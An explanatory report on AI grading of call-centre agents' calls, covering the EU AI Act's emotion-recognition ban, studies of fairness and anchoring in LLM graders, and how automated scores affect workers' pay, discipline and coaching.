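The Commission's guidelines limit the ban in Article 5(1)(f) to emotions inferred from biometric data, which the Act defines as data from the technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. The article does not mention biometric data, but the Commission adds this limit so that the ban matches the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Software may therefore infer irritation from the words that a chat agent types but not from the rhythm of the typing. The guidelines' example of permitted text analysis is a written article. The same logic should apply to a call transcript, because the sentiment tool analyses only the words, even though a speech recogniser processed the voice to produce them. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*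 points out that the guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree.

The concerns in the Act about accuracy and unequal power apply to text as well as voices. In the results from Dutta and colleagues, the language model that read only transcripts was less accurate on average than the best voice-only model. There is still a case for treating voices differently, because people choose their words more deliberately than their pitch, and a worker can read a transcript and dispute it.

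Under the Commission's reading, an EU employer may still run sentiment analysis on transcripts of employees' calls, use a language model to judge their empathy from the words, and measure their speaking speed and interruptions. The GDPR still applies, and countries or collective agreements can set stricter rules. A grading model that processes the audio directly is riskier, because the Act probably forbids using tone of voice to answer an ordinary rubric question such as "Did the agent sound caring?"

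Tools that monitor customers' emotions on calls may also pick up those of employees. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the guidelines deal only superficially with this case, and that it is unclear whether the ban covers emotion detection as a secondary feature of, say, a transcription tool. Employers can avoid the problem by recording the speakers on separate channels and sending only the customer's voice for analysis. Analysing customers' emotions counts as high-risk under the Act, with stricter duties due from December 2027.

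However, the employer might then count the customer's anger in the agent's rating. The guidelines mention helping staff as one reason a centre might track customers' emotions, but do not discuss using the results to grade staff. The ban on reading emotions from workers' voices may therefore push employers towards rating workers on customers' emotions, the measure workers control least. To avoid this, an employer can keep customers' emotions out of individual ratings and use them to find customers who need a call back, or agents who need a break after a bad call.

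## Different scores for the same work

A fair grader would give a call the same score whoever took it. To test whether a model does this, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues took transcripts of real calls, changed details that should not affect the grade, and had the same model grade every version. If two versions get different grades, the cause is either the edit or the model's inconsistency. Comparing the average scores of men and women, or of agents in different countries, can't show whether a model is fair in this way, because the groups may differ in experience or handle different customers.

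The researchers tested 18 models on 3,000 transcripts from 12 industries, including healthcare, insurance and food delivery. They also tested eight of the models on 1,200 shorter calls generated by software.

### Thirteen kinds of edit

Four of the 13 kinds of edit changed the agent's apparent gender, ethnicity, religion or disability. An agent called Monica became Dmitri Volkov in one version, and in another call the customer called the agent "ma'am" instead of "sir". For ethnicity and religion, one test replaced only the name, and another also added phrases meant to suggest the group, such as "Inshallah", "God bless" or a remark about morning chai. To suggest a disability, the researchers inserted lines in which, for example, the agent mentioned using a screen reader.

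Five kinds of edit added a note above the conversation without changing the conversation itself. The note might give the agent's last ten QA scores, earlier coaching notes, the agent's job title and length of service, the customer's VIP status, or the weather at the time of the call. The other four reworded the agent's lines to change how direct, polite, formal or emotional they were. For instance, "Sorry about that" became "I apologize for the inconvenience".

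Claude 4 Sonnet then checked whether each edited conversation had kept its meaning. It rejected 20 percent of the versions with religious phrases and 16 percent of those with ethnic ones, but very few of those with only a name changed. Observe.AI's own reviewers confirmed about 98 percent or more of the versions that passed.

The study has two main measures. The counterfactual flip rate is how often a yes or no verdict differs between two versions of a call, and the mean absolute score difference is how far apart their scores are:

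counterfactual flip rate = pairs of versions with different verdicts / (N × P)

mean absolute score difference = sum of the gaps between paired scores / (N × P)

N is the number of transcripts, and P is the number of possible pairs among the versions of one transcript. Two genders form one pair, and the six ethnic groups in the study form 15. "Absolute" means that scores of 60 and 80 count as a gap of 20, whichever version scored higher.

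Suppose a model grades six versions of a call, each with a name from a different ethnic group, and passes five of them. The failed version differs from each of the other five, so five of the 15 pairs have different verdicts, or 33 percent. If the model passes three versions and fails three, nine pairs differ, or 60 percent. The flip rate is the share of pairs that differ, so it is lower than the share of calls where changing the name can change the verdict. Ethnic names had an average flip rate of 6.0 percent, so between 10 and 18 percent of calls had versions with different verdicts.

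### What changed the verdicts

The table gives average flip rates for most of the edits.

| What differed between versions | Real calls, 18 models | Generated calls, 8 models |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Ethnicity, name only | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Ethnicity, name and phrases | 9.7% | 7.7% |
| Religion, name only | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| Religion, name and phrases | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| Agent's past scores | 9.0% | 5.5% |
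| Agent's past coaching notes | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Customer's status | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| Directness | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Politeness | 6.9% | 7.7% |
| Formality | 7.1% | 10.9% |
| Emotional expression | 7.9% | 9.6% |

Old coaching notes had by far the largest effect. They also changed the score given with the model's new notes on weaknesses by an average of 25.6 points out of 100, compared with 14.9 points for past scores and 3.5 for gender.

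The models' average flip rates across all the edits to real calls ranged from 5.4 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0 percent for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Larger models usually had lower rates. Amazon's Nova Premier had a rate of 6.9 percent, compared with 9.9 to 10.8 percent for the three smaller Nova models.

Accuracy was a poor guide to a model's flip rate. GPT-5 mini, on its low reasoning setting, gave the correct verdict on 81 percent of the original questions and had a flip rate of 6.3 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku was almost as accurate but had a flip rate of 10.6 percent. The rates can differ this way because accuracy doesn't measure whether a model makes the same mistakes on both versions. If a model is 80 percent accurate on each version, its mistakes might fall on the same calls, for a flip rate of zero, or on entirely different calls, for a flip rate of 40 percent. High accuracy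 does limit the flip rate, though. When the right answer is the same for both versions, every flip includes one wrong verdict, so a model that is 94 percent accurate on each version can flip at most 12 percent of the time.

The models ranked differently on the generated calls. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best model on real calls, had an average flip rate of 9.8 percent on the generated ones, the second highest of the eight. Llama 3.2 3B, the worst on real calls, had a rate of 9.1 percent, and Nova Lite did better than the larger Nova Pro. A model that an employer picks for its fairness in someone else's test may therefore be less fair on the employer's own calls.

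Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that the agent's style had unexpectedly little effect on the models' verdicts on real calls, but on the generated calls, formality and emotional expression changed more verdicts than gender or ethnicity did. The real calls averaged 196 turns and the generated ones 36, so the difference may arise because a few rewritten lines made up more of a generated call. If so, style may matter more in short calls and chats than the main results suggest.

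### Bias or inconsistency

Some verdicts would have changed without any edit, because the models gave different verdicts on identical transcripts 3.8 percent of the time. Subtracting this from the flip rates leaves about 2 percentage points for ethnic names, 3 for gender, 6 for ethnic names with added phrases and nearly 13 for coaching notes. On a rubric of 50 questions, changing the agent's name to one from another ethnic group would change about three verdicts per call, but running the model again on the same transcript would change about two.

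The models varied greatly in how consistently they scored identical transcripts. DeepSeek-R1's flip rate on edited transcripts was 10.9 percent, less than two points above its rate on unedited ones, so most of its apparent unfairness may be inconsistency. Claude 3.5 Haiku had nearly the same flip rate on edited transcripts but was perfectly consistent on identical text, so having it grade a call again would not help an agent who disputed its verdict.

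Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that the flips above this baseline are systematic and represent unfairness, which seems too strong, at least for names. A model can give consistent answers to identical text and still change a borderline verdict after any small edit, even one unrelated to identity. Replacing John with Michael as well as with Sathya would show whether the change to Sathya flips more verdicts, which would be a better comparison.

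The study did include something close to this, in the notes about the weather, the phone system or the queue. On the generated calls, these notes flipped 6.9 percent of verdicts, which is more than gender or names from different ethnic groups did, and only slightly less than names with ethnic phrases. Even for Haiku, such notes flipped 4.5 percent of verdicts and ethnic names 4.1 percent. It's hard to argue from these figures that the models have a particular problem with names. The evidence of a problem is stronger for coaching notes, which flipped 12.3 percent of verdicts.

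Some of the edits also changed things that a grader may legitimately consider. One of the published rubric questions penalizes agents for sounding "robotic, scripted, or overly formal", so a model that fails the very formal version of a call on that question is following the rubric. In an example of a white agent, the edited transcript includes "howdy folks, how's it going?", which some employers would mark down from anyone. The screen reader line also warns the customer of a delay. In one test of directness, the agent in the original transcript was "unable able to cancel our refund completed payments", while the rewritten versions were in clean English, so a model that scored them higher might have been responding to their clarity.

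A smaller problem is that Claude 4 Sonnet was also the checker. It removed versions whose meaning it judged to have changed, and these may have included some that would have flipped its own verdict. This could have made its result on the real calls look better than it was, though its result on the generated calls was poor despite the same check.

Outsiders cannot settle these questions with the original data because the real transcripts are proprietary, though the researchers have promised to release the generated calls and their code. Observe.AI is a vendor with an interest in flattering results, so these unflattering ones are somewhat easier to believe.

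### Which way the verdicts flip

A flip rate also does not show who loses. Suppose an employer changes the agent's name from John to Sathya in transcripts with 1,000 verdicts, and 60 of them change. If 30 passes become fails and 30 fails become passes, the two names have the same pass rate. If 45 passes become fails and only 15 fails become passes, Sathya's pass rate is three percentage points lower. The flip rate is 6 percent in both cases. The missing figure is the difference between the two kinds of flip:

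gap in pass rates = (passes lost − passes gained) / verdicts compared

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues report how often verdicts flipped for each kind of edit, but not which groups gained or lost. Their opening illustration shows a model giving opposite verdicts on the same call for a woman and a man, but another call could show the reverse. The mean absolute score difference also leaves out which group scored higher. The study therefore shows that irrelevant details can change a grade, but not that the models mark down women, Muslims or Indian agents.

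Flips that are equally likely to help and to hurt affect an agent's overall rating much less than a consistent gap does. An agent who takes 800 calls a month, each scored on 50 questions, receives 40,000 verdicts, and over that many the flips will mostly cancel out. A gap of three percentage points would mean 1,200 fewer favorable verdicts every month. If the employer ranks its agents and their scores are close together, that gap could keep the same people near the bottom all year.

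### Why removing names is not enough

The simplest protection is to remove the agent's name, and an employer has little reason not to. Software can replace it with "Agent" throughout the transcript, even where the customer says it. But the agent's way of speaking remains, and other research suggests that it matters more than the name.

Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, studied job interviews, where the model's task is similar. They had 100 job seekers in India and 100 in Britain and Ireland record answers to five standard interview questions. Whisper transcribed the recordings, and the researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then rated each transcript from 1 to 5, with instructions not to speculate about the candidate's background.

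Both models rated the Indian transcripts lower than the British ones on hireability, positive impression and storytelling. Median ratings ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian group and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the British group. GPT-4o also rated the Indian group lower on self-promotion, but Gemini did not.

The researchers next checked whether the gap could be due to word variety, sentence length, ease of reading, or the use of hedges such as "maybe" and confident words such as "certainly". After they controlled for all of these, GPT-4o still rated British transcripts 0.44 points higher for hireability and 0.83 points higher for storytelling.

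GPT-4o's ratings differed between the two countries with the names removed from the transcripts. In a separate test, Rao and colleagues put names back into 50 of the Indian transcripts. They made eight versions of each, with names that suggested a man or a woman, northern or southern India, and a higher or lower caste. Region and caste made no significant difference to the ratings. Gender had small effects on two of the four ratings, but these disappeared in a stricter comparison.

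The two groups were too different to prove that the models prefer British ways of speaking, though that is the most obvious explanation. All the Indians were students aged 18 to 23. Half of the British group were 30 or older, and some probably had more work experience to talk about, which would help anyone in an interview. Whisper may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents, although Rao and colleagues checked 30 percent of the transcripts and found that most errors were in names of people, places and organisations, which they had removed. Having recruiters in both countries rate the same transcripts would help to separate these explanations.

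Names can matter in other settings. Rao and colleagues cite work by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models that screened CVs disadvantaged black and female names even when the CVs were otherwise identical. A CV is short and has the name at the top, whereas a 20-minute call may include the agent's name only once, in the greeting. That may partly explain why the interview study's results were different. An employer that scores short chats with a name beside every message should not assume that those results apply to its system.

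### What a transcript reveals

Even without a name, a model can infer something about a speaker's background from word choice and grammar, because it learned from text by people of many backgrounds. An Indian agent might say "kindly revert", and an agent from Texas might say "y'all". Neither phrase affects the quality of the service, but a model may treat such phrases as signs of poor quality if they appeared more often in text that people rated poorly, or less often in the polished writing that models learn from.

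In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), Yang, Raković and colleagues tested the first part of this explanation on essays by American school students. They asked GPT-4o to guess from the text alone whether the writer was a native English speaker. It gave a definite answer for nearly 99 percent of the essays and was right about 82 percent of the time.

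That figure is lower than a program would have scored by always guessing "native", because about 90 percent of the writers were native speakers. The clearest evidence comes from essays on distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were not native speakers. GPT-4o classified 86 percent of the writers of these essays correctly, compared with 75 percent for always guessing "native". It mostly declined to guess the writer's gender.

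GPT-4o scored the essays in a separate session. When it had correctly identified the writer's language background, its scoring errors were about 0.2 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones, on a scale of 1 to 6. When it had not, there was little difference. Errors include scores that are too high as well as too low, so non-native writers did not necessarily lose marks. The result also does not prove that the model used its guess, because essays with many signs of a second language may be both easier to identify and harder to score. Still, an employer cannot assume that removing the name from a transcript hides the employee's language background from the model.

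In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) give stronger evidence that style can lower a grade. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then made three more versions of each answer, one with grammatical mistakes, one in informal language and one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal answer explained how to solve an equation and ended with "boom x = 4". Two freely available models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded every version from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

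The table shows how many points the models took off essays, compared with the original version.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the same changes made almost no difference. The largest significant penalty was 0.4 points, which Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing in mathematics. Apparently the models could ignore a student's writing style when there was a definite answer to check, but not when they had to form an overall impression.

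Some of the penalty for essays may be fair, since rewriting an argument in slang can make it less clear. The exact size of the penalty is also uncertain, because there were only 20 essays per subject and style. But the direction was the same for both models and all three changes, and it is clear who gets lower scores, which it was not in the study of call centres.

A contact centre's rubric contains both objective and subjective questions. Checking whether the agent asked for a date of birth is closer to marking a mathematics problem, while judging whether the agent sounded professional is closer to marking an essay. An employer that wants to protect agents with non-standard English can therefore do more by giving subjective questions less weight, or rewriting them to check for required actions, than by deleting names.

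The company could also have software rewrite every transcript in standard English before grading. That would hide many of the clues, but it would add another model that can make mistakes, and it would remove the evidence needed to answer any question about how the agent spoke. Editing the transcript doesn't help if the grading model takes in the audio directly, because the model still receives the agent's accent and voice.

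### How one bad rating affects the next

Past scores and coaching notes are easier to deal with because they are not part of the call. An employer might include them so the model can comment on an agent's progress, but this risks anchoring, where an earlier score or opinion pulls a new judgement towards it.

Suppose an agent's work deserves a score of 80 every month, but in January a bad batch of transcripts brings the score down to 50. A model that is given only February's calls will score them at 80. If the model is also given the previous score, and this pulls each new score 30 percent of the way towards it, February's score will be 71, March's about 77 and April's about 79. January's error has lowered the next three scores, and a manager who looks at the chart will see what looks like a slow recovery, even though the agent's work never changed.

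Written notes could be worse, because their influence may not fade. If the old note is "needs more empathy", a model may look harder for missing empathy, find an example in a 20-minute call, and write the same criticism. The new note then goes into the next prompt. After a few months, the employee has a long record of the same weakness, although every entry may stem from the first one.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues interpret their results as anchoring, which is the most likely explanation. But they measured only whether old notes change new verdicts, not whether the verdicts move towards the old opinion. A model could also do the opposite and rate an average call highly because the agent's record is bad. The 30 percent in the example is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the effect over several months of real scoring.

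There is a reasonable case for showing the history to whoever writes the coaching notes, because a good coach remembers what an agent has been working on and says so when it improves. But the history has no bearing on whether the agent checked the caller's identity this morning. An employer can separate grading from coaching by having the model grade the call without any records, locking those grades, and then adding the old notes to a second prompt that writes the advice. The employer can also withhold the agent's job title and the customer's status during grading, unless the rubric sets different standards for trainees or VIPs.

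### Telling the model to be fair

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tried to solve the problem by giving eight models a prompt that listed what to ignore, including names, accents in writing, past scores, politeness and emotional tone. The average flip rate fell by about 2.4 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick improved the most, by 4.2 points, and Claude 4 Sonnet improved by 2.5, while Claude 3.5 Haiku got very slightly worse.

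That is a useful gain for a few lines of text, but part of it may come from the prompt's rule that missing evidence means a "no". A model that answers "no" more readily will flip less often, since one that always answered "no" would never flip. The published results for this prompt do not include accuracy, so they cannot show whether the verdicts became fairer or only more uniform.

In Jadhav and colleagues' test, models took off up to 1.9 points for a style that the prompt had told them to accept, which is another reason not to rely on instructions. Every model received the instructions, so they may have helped a little, but they clearly did not remove the penalty. It also makes little sense to tell a model to ignore an agent's past scores when the employer can leave them out.

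An employer can run a version of the 18-model test on its own calls. It needs a few hundred transcripts and names from the groups that work there. It should swap names between groups, and also within the same group to show how many verdicts flip with any change of name. For each question, it should count passes lost and passes gained separately. This will find bias based on names, but not bias based on speech. To check for bias based on speech, the employer can have people grade a sample of calls from agents with different language backgrounds and see whether the model grades one group more harshly than the people do. This check will miss the bias if the people are as harsh on that group as the model is.

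### The same test for supervisors

Human appraisal has the same weaknesses. Researchers have long sent employers matching CVs under different names and found that the name affects who gets an interview. A supervisor who listens to a call hears the agent's accent, usually knows the agent, and may well remember last month's bad review. An employer can withhold information from an AI scorer by deleting a line from its prompt, but can't remove what a supervisor already knows.

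Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' annotators graded only the original transcripts, so there is no human flip rate to compare with the models' 5 to 13 percent, and we can't conclude that software is fairer. A human flip rate is hard to measure because a person who grades the same call twice will remember it. If different people graded the different versions, their ordinary disagreements would count as flips. A model can grade each version in a fresh session with no memory of the others, so its biases are much easier to measure than a supervisor's.

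A model's scoring errors are also harder to escape than a supervisor's. In a call centre with ten supervisors, an agent whom one of them underrates will probably have other calls graded by someone else, and may be able to move to another team. A single model grades all the teams, and other employers may license the same one, so an agent whose way of speaking it scores too low will still be underrated after changing teams and may be after changing employers.

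## What scores do to pay, discipline and behaviour

A single call's score rarely matters much to an agent, because employers pay, coach and dismiss people based on many scores combined. How they combine the scores can matter as much as the accuracy of each one.

They usually start with an average over a week or a month. An employer may compare this average with a fixed target, rank the agents by it, or combine it with other measures, such as how quickly the agent deals with calls. With invented weights, a combined rating might be:

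rating = 0.4 × call score + 0.4 × speed score + 0.2 × punctuality score

An agent with a call score of 90, a speed score of 60 and perfect punctuality gets a rating of 36 + 24 + 20 = 80. If she spends more time with each customer, raising her call score by five points but lowering her speed score by ten, her rating drops to 78. The manager who chose those weights has in effect told her to hurry, perhaps without meaning to.

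Christl found that contact centre software uses such ratings in several ways. Dashboards and alerts pick out "outliers" and help managers arrange coaching for them. Some products show a team's figures on a wall display, or award points during the day for desired behaviour and have agents compete for them. Vendors' manuals don't show how many employers switch these features on, but Christl notes that default settings and vendors' recommendations can influence the choice.

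### When more calls make an error look certain

Scoring every call largely answers the old complaint that a few unlucky calls could decide an agent's rating. The remaining influence of luck is the sampling error, the typical gap between an agent's observed pass rate and the rate that the same agent would get over an unlimited number of similar calls. For one yes or no question per call, and treating the calls as independent, the formula is:

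sampling error = √(pass rate × (1 − pass rate) / number of calls)

If an agent passes 86 percent of calls, the sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points over 200 calls and 0.8 points over 2,000. The agent's long-run pass rate will usually be within two sampling errors of the observed rate, so a manager can say it is probably between 81 and 91 percent after 200 calls, and between 84.4 and 87.6 percent after 2,000.

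But suppose the agent's work deserves 89 percent, and the speech recogniser's errors with her accent lower her score to 86. Scoring more calls doesn't shrink that gap. After 200 calls, 89 is still inside the manager's range, and a careful manager might hesitate to criticise her, but after 2,000 the range is so much narrower that 89 is well outside it, and the manager will be confident that she is worse than she is.

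The table compares her with an equally good agent whom the software scores correctly. The employer sets a target of 88 percent and gives a formal warning to anyone who misses it three review periods in a row.

| Outcome | Scored correctly | Loses 3 points to accent |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the target, 200 calls | 28% | 76% |
| Misses the target, 2,000 calls | 7% | over 99% |
| Gets a warning, 200 calls per period | 2% | 44% |
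| Gets a warning, 2,000 calls per period | under 0.1% | nearly 99% |

The extra calls protect the first agent from bad luck, but they also remove the second agent's chance of good luck, which was all that kept her from a warning.

Rankings have the same problem. In a team of 20 equally good agents, each would come last 5 percent of the time by chance. If the AI scores one of them three points lower because of her accent, she will come last about a third of the time when the ranking uses 200 calls, and almost every time when it uses 2,000. A ranking also puts somebody last even when everyone on the team is excellent.

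Calls are not fully independent. When a company's website breaks, for instance, its agents may get a week of furious callers. The true sampling error is therefore larger than the formula gives. A manager can reduce this error by waiting for more data, but that won't remove a penalty that recurs on call after call, whether it comes from the speech recogniser, the model's bias towards certain kinds of English or old coaching notes.

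### Bonuses in British call centres

Some British call centres tie pay to automated scores. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) draws on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call centre workers and interviews with union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3 percent of agents worked under constant voice recording, which typically included sentiment analysis. The union representatives said sentiment measures could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40 percent.

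The 40 percent applies to the bonus, not the whole wage. For an agent who earns £2,000 a month plus a bonus of up to £250, at most £100 a month would depend on sentiment, or about 4 percent of her total pay. That is still £1,200 a year, a lot of money to someone on that wage.

How much a scoring error costs an agent depends on the bonus formula. If a £100 bonus rises steadily from £0 at a score of 70 to £100 at 90, each point is worth £5, and a three-point penalty costs her £15. If the employer pays the whole £100 at 88 and nothing below, an agent whose score falls from 89 to 86 because of the same penalty loses the full £100. A sliding scale is a much safer choice for an employer that doubts the accuracy of its scores.

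Agents also reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software arrived. Managers and outside developers usually assured them that it analysed only the technical content of a conversation. Many agents doubted this and thought the software might mark people down for their tone or accent, or for being neurodivergent. They could not check because they did not know the scoring criteria. Many managers also seemed to understand little of how the algorithms worked.

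Pannini and Benassi's evidence is better for some of these points than for others. With a random sample of 700, their figure of 81.3 percent for constant recording would be accurate to within about three percentage points. But people choose whether to answer a workplace survey, and those who dislike the monitoring may be keener to answer, so the real error could be larger. Even so, the figure is high enough to show that constant recording is normal in these two industries, though not that software adjusts the pay of that many agents.

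The 40 percent figure comes from the interviews and is a maximum. It is good evidence that some employers have such a scheme, since union representatives negotiate over pay and are likely to know the rules, but it doesn't show how many employers do or how much agents typically lose. The reports of falling scores are the hardest to interpret. The software may have been wrong, been stricter than supervisors who liked their staff, or found mistakes that small samples had missed. An employer could find out which by having people regrade the same calls, including some from before the change.

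According to the interviews, management in many of the workplaces consulted the representatives only after deciding to adopt the software, so the representatives had little chance to influence how scores would affect pay or discipline. People seemed less negative about the software where a manager could correct its mistakes.

### Coaching or discipline

Employers can use the same software in very different ways. In Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings*, customer service agents in India described a product that assessed their calls and predicted how customers would rate them. Some employers used these assessments only for coaching, and their agents could take the advice that made sense and ignore the rest. Other employers used them directly in performance evaluations, which often left out the reasons a call had gone badly, and the results seemed arbitrary to the agents.

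Agents in Europe also put much of the blame on management. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (2026), Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe interviewed 22 call centre workers in Britain, at BT and the outsourcing company Teleperformance, and 12 at Teleperformance in Greece. The interviews took place in 2022 and early 2023, before most employers could have had a language model grade their calls, but the workers described the targets and bonuses that automated scores now feed into.

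At Teleperformance in Greece, one worker's bonus depended on her statistics and two evaluations a week. Managers also compiled league tables, and she felt that her team was no longer really a team because "everyone performs for themselves". A BT worker said his record suffered if he started a break a minute or two late, even when a customer had kept him on the line. Several BT workers thought the damage depended on the manager, because a lenient one might overlook a late break while another could use the statistics to push out someone he disliked.

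Dencik and colleagues recruited many of these people through trade unions and other interviewees, so the group probably includes more critics than a random sample would. With 34 people, the study can't show how common any experience is. It is more useful for explaining how a statistic comes to hurt someone, which a fixed-answer survey can easily miss.

The best figures on coaching and discipline come from the United States. For *Making Call Center Jobs Better* (2020), Doellgast and O'Brady surveyed 2,100 call centre workers represented by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), mostly in December 2017. About 70 percent felt that their employer used monitoring data primarily for discipline, and around 30 percent agreed that it helped develop their skills. Seventy-seven percent described their stress as high or very high. Stress was higher among workers who faced frequent formal discipline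 and those eligible for individual performance bonuses, and lower among those with team bonuses.

In *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, O'Brady and Doellgast (2021) later analysed 1,894 of the responses to estimate how closely monitoring and performance targets were linked to emotional exhaustion, measured by how often workers felt, for example, burned out from their work. Workers who agreed more strongly that monitoring helped them develop were less exhausted, by 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of agreement. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, so this is a modest but real difference. The link between reasonable performance targets and lower exhaustion was slightly stronger, at 0.29.

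Only 5.4 percent of the workers whom O'Brady and Doellgast tried to reach replied, and each answered all the questions at once. Exhaustion may make workers judge the same monitoring more harshly, which could explain part of the link. But the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024), an American research organisation, found a similar pattern. Worse health had no apparent link to monitoring that supports workers, but a much stronger link to monitoring that disciplines them or discourages them from speaking up.

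Newer tools seem to divide in a similar way. Salaam's *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce* reports a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 CWA members, which the union ran with Cornell and McMaster universities. Most respondents thought that automated feedback tools made their stress worse, but tools that helped them find information or supported their training were associated with higher job satisfaction. Salaam is an officer of the union and was arguing for new laws, but the union would probably not have publicised the second finding if it were simply opposed to AI.

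Scoring every call also gives a manager far more material for discipline. An excellent agent who passes 98 percent of the questions on a 50-question rubric fails one question per call on average, so over 800 calls a month the software records about 800 failures. A reviewer who checked 3 percent of her calls would have found about 24. Even if every verdict is correct, a manager who wants to get rid of her can now pick the 20 worst of the 800 failures and present them as her record.

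In unionised American and Canadian workplaces, employers generally need a good reason to dismiss someone. Sean O'Brady, interviewed by Isaacs (2026) in *Angry callers, complex calls*, explains that a union could once answer a complaint about a bad call by pointing to the agent's good statistics over the past year, but managers can now search transcripts for every error by someone who has complained about conditions or taken a lot of leave. Arbitrators, who decide such disputes, often do not see that the employer has targeted the person. The obvious defence is to compare the agent's record with those of colleagues, but the employer holds the data.

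According to O'Brady, some unions have negotiated agreements that restrict managers' use of performance data for discipline, and one agreement forbids keyword searches of calls. His team also studied workplaces in Germany and Italy where employers may monitor teams but not individuals. That would protect an agent from having her calls searched, but it would also make it harder to coach her on her own mistakes.

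AI used elsewhere in a call centre can also lower agents' scores. *Study finds AI introduction has worsened conditions and rising emotional labour* (Lee, 2026) reports a South Korean union federation's survey of 168 call centre workers in autumn 2025. The average number of complaints each worker handled per day rose from 8.55 to 10.08 after AI was introduced, and 60.8 percent said their conditions had got worse. The survey covered AI systems in general, not call scoring specifically. But O'Brady plausibly attributes angrier calls to chatbots, which take the simple questions and leave agents with the customers they have failed to help. An employer that counts customers' sentiment in agents' ratings would then mark agents down for the chatbot's failures.

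### Whether scoring improves the work

Coaching based on automated analysis can make agents better at their jobs. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied 147 agents at a large European financial company. Trainers used to pick three calls per agent to discuss in regular one-to-one sessions, and agents often objected that the calls were unrepresentative. In May and July 2023, the company gave the trainers of four teams an analysis of every call, covering its topic, the time spent talking, silent and on hold, and habits such as filler words. A fifth team's trainers received theirs in November. The software analysed all five teams' calls, so the comparison measures the effect of giving trainers the analysis.

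Calls became about 60 seconds, or 9 percent, shorter. The drop was 17 percent for agents with less than four months' experience and 7 percent for the others. The newcomers mainly needed less time to look things up while the customer was on hold, and they improved most on subjects they had found difficult. Experienced agents used fewer filler words and hedged less. Customer satisfaction rose by about 5 percent. That result is statistically weak, and customers rated only 7 percent of calls, but it gives no sign that agents were rushing people off the phone.

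The software in this study was simpler than a language model and did not communicate with the agents. Agents never had direct access to the data, and the trainers decided what to share with them. Fouarge and colleagues report that both trainers and agents liked the arrangement, partly because the data could confirm or correct a trainer's impression.

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that separated the quality of AI feedback from people's reaction to it. A financial services company randomly assigned 265 employees to get feedback from software or from a manager. It also randomly varied which source it told them the feedback came from, so some who received the software's feedback believed a manager had written it. Employees with the software's feedback performed 12.9 percent better than those with a manager's,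 apparently because the software found more mistakes and suggested more ways to correct each one. Employees who believed their feedback came from AI performed 5.4 percent worse than those who believed it came from a person.

If the two effects simply combine, openly using AI would still bring a gain of about 7 percent. An employer could gain more by hiding the software, but that would be unlawful in Europe and wrong anywhere. The loss from disclosure was smaller among long-serving staff, so Tong and colleagues suggest giving them AI feedback and leaving newcomers to human managers. Another option may be to have human trainers use the software's analysis with newcomers, who did very well under that arrangement in the study by Fouarge and colleagues.

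Giving agents a dashboard seems to have less effect. *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment that Hisham Abdulhalim and four colleagues ran with support staff at an American software company. One group had the usual coaching. Others could also open a dashboard with daily feedback based on a model's estimate of their customers' satisfaction, and some of them saw their team's average next to their own result.

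Offering the dashboard had a limited effect overall. Agents who chose to look at it improved, but they improved less if it included the comparison with the team. Those who looked may already have been keener to improve, so forcing everyone to look might not help. Nordqvist also points out that the study measured success by the model's own estimate. An agent could have learned to talk in a way that raised the estimate without making any customer happier. Three of the researchers were current or former employees of the company.

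The evidence for monitoring without coaching is poor. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a 2022 analysis by Daniel Ravid, a management researcher, which combined studies of more than 23,000 people, including call centre workers. He found that performance did not correlate with the amount of monitoring, but every type of monitoring tended to increase stress. Cornelius König, a psychologist who reviewed the research in 2025, also found little sign of a benefit. He thinks people may try harder for a while and then get used to being monitored.

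Results varied around these averages. In a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, a freelancing website, the best performers became nearly 20 percent less productive when they were allowed to switch off their monitoring software but not told why. There was no such drop when they were told that this was a reward for good work. The monitoring may have helped, but praise apparently worked just as well. Ravid also found that workers were more satisfied and felt more fairly treated when they clearly understood how and why their employer monitored them.

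On this evidence, scores have little effect until someone uses them to teach the agent. An employer that cuts its trainers to pay for scoring software may lose the teaching that makes the scores effective.

### How agents adapt to the rubric

Agents soon learn what raises their scores. This is mostly good for factual questions. An agent who knows that the identity check is scored will remember to do it, which is the purpose of the question.

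Empathy is different because agents can earn the points with a stock phrase. The safe strategy is to say "I understand how frustrating this must be" on every call, even to a customer who only wants to change an address. Once every agent does this, they all pass, and the question no longer distinguishes a kind agent from an indifferent one. A manager who sees the team's score rise from 60 to 95 percent may well mistakenly conclude that the coaching has worked.

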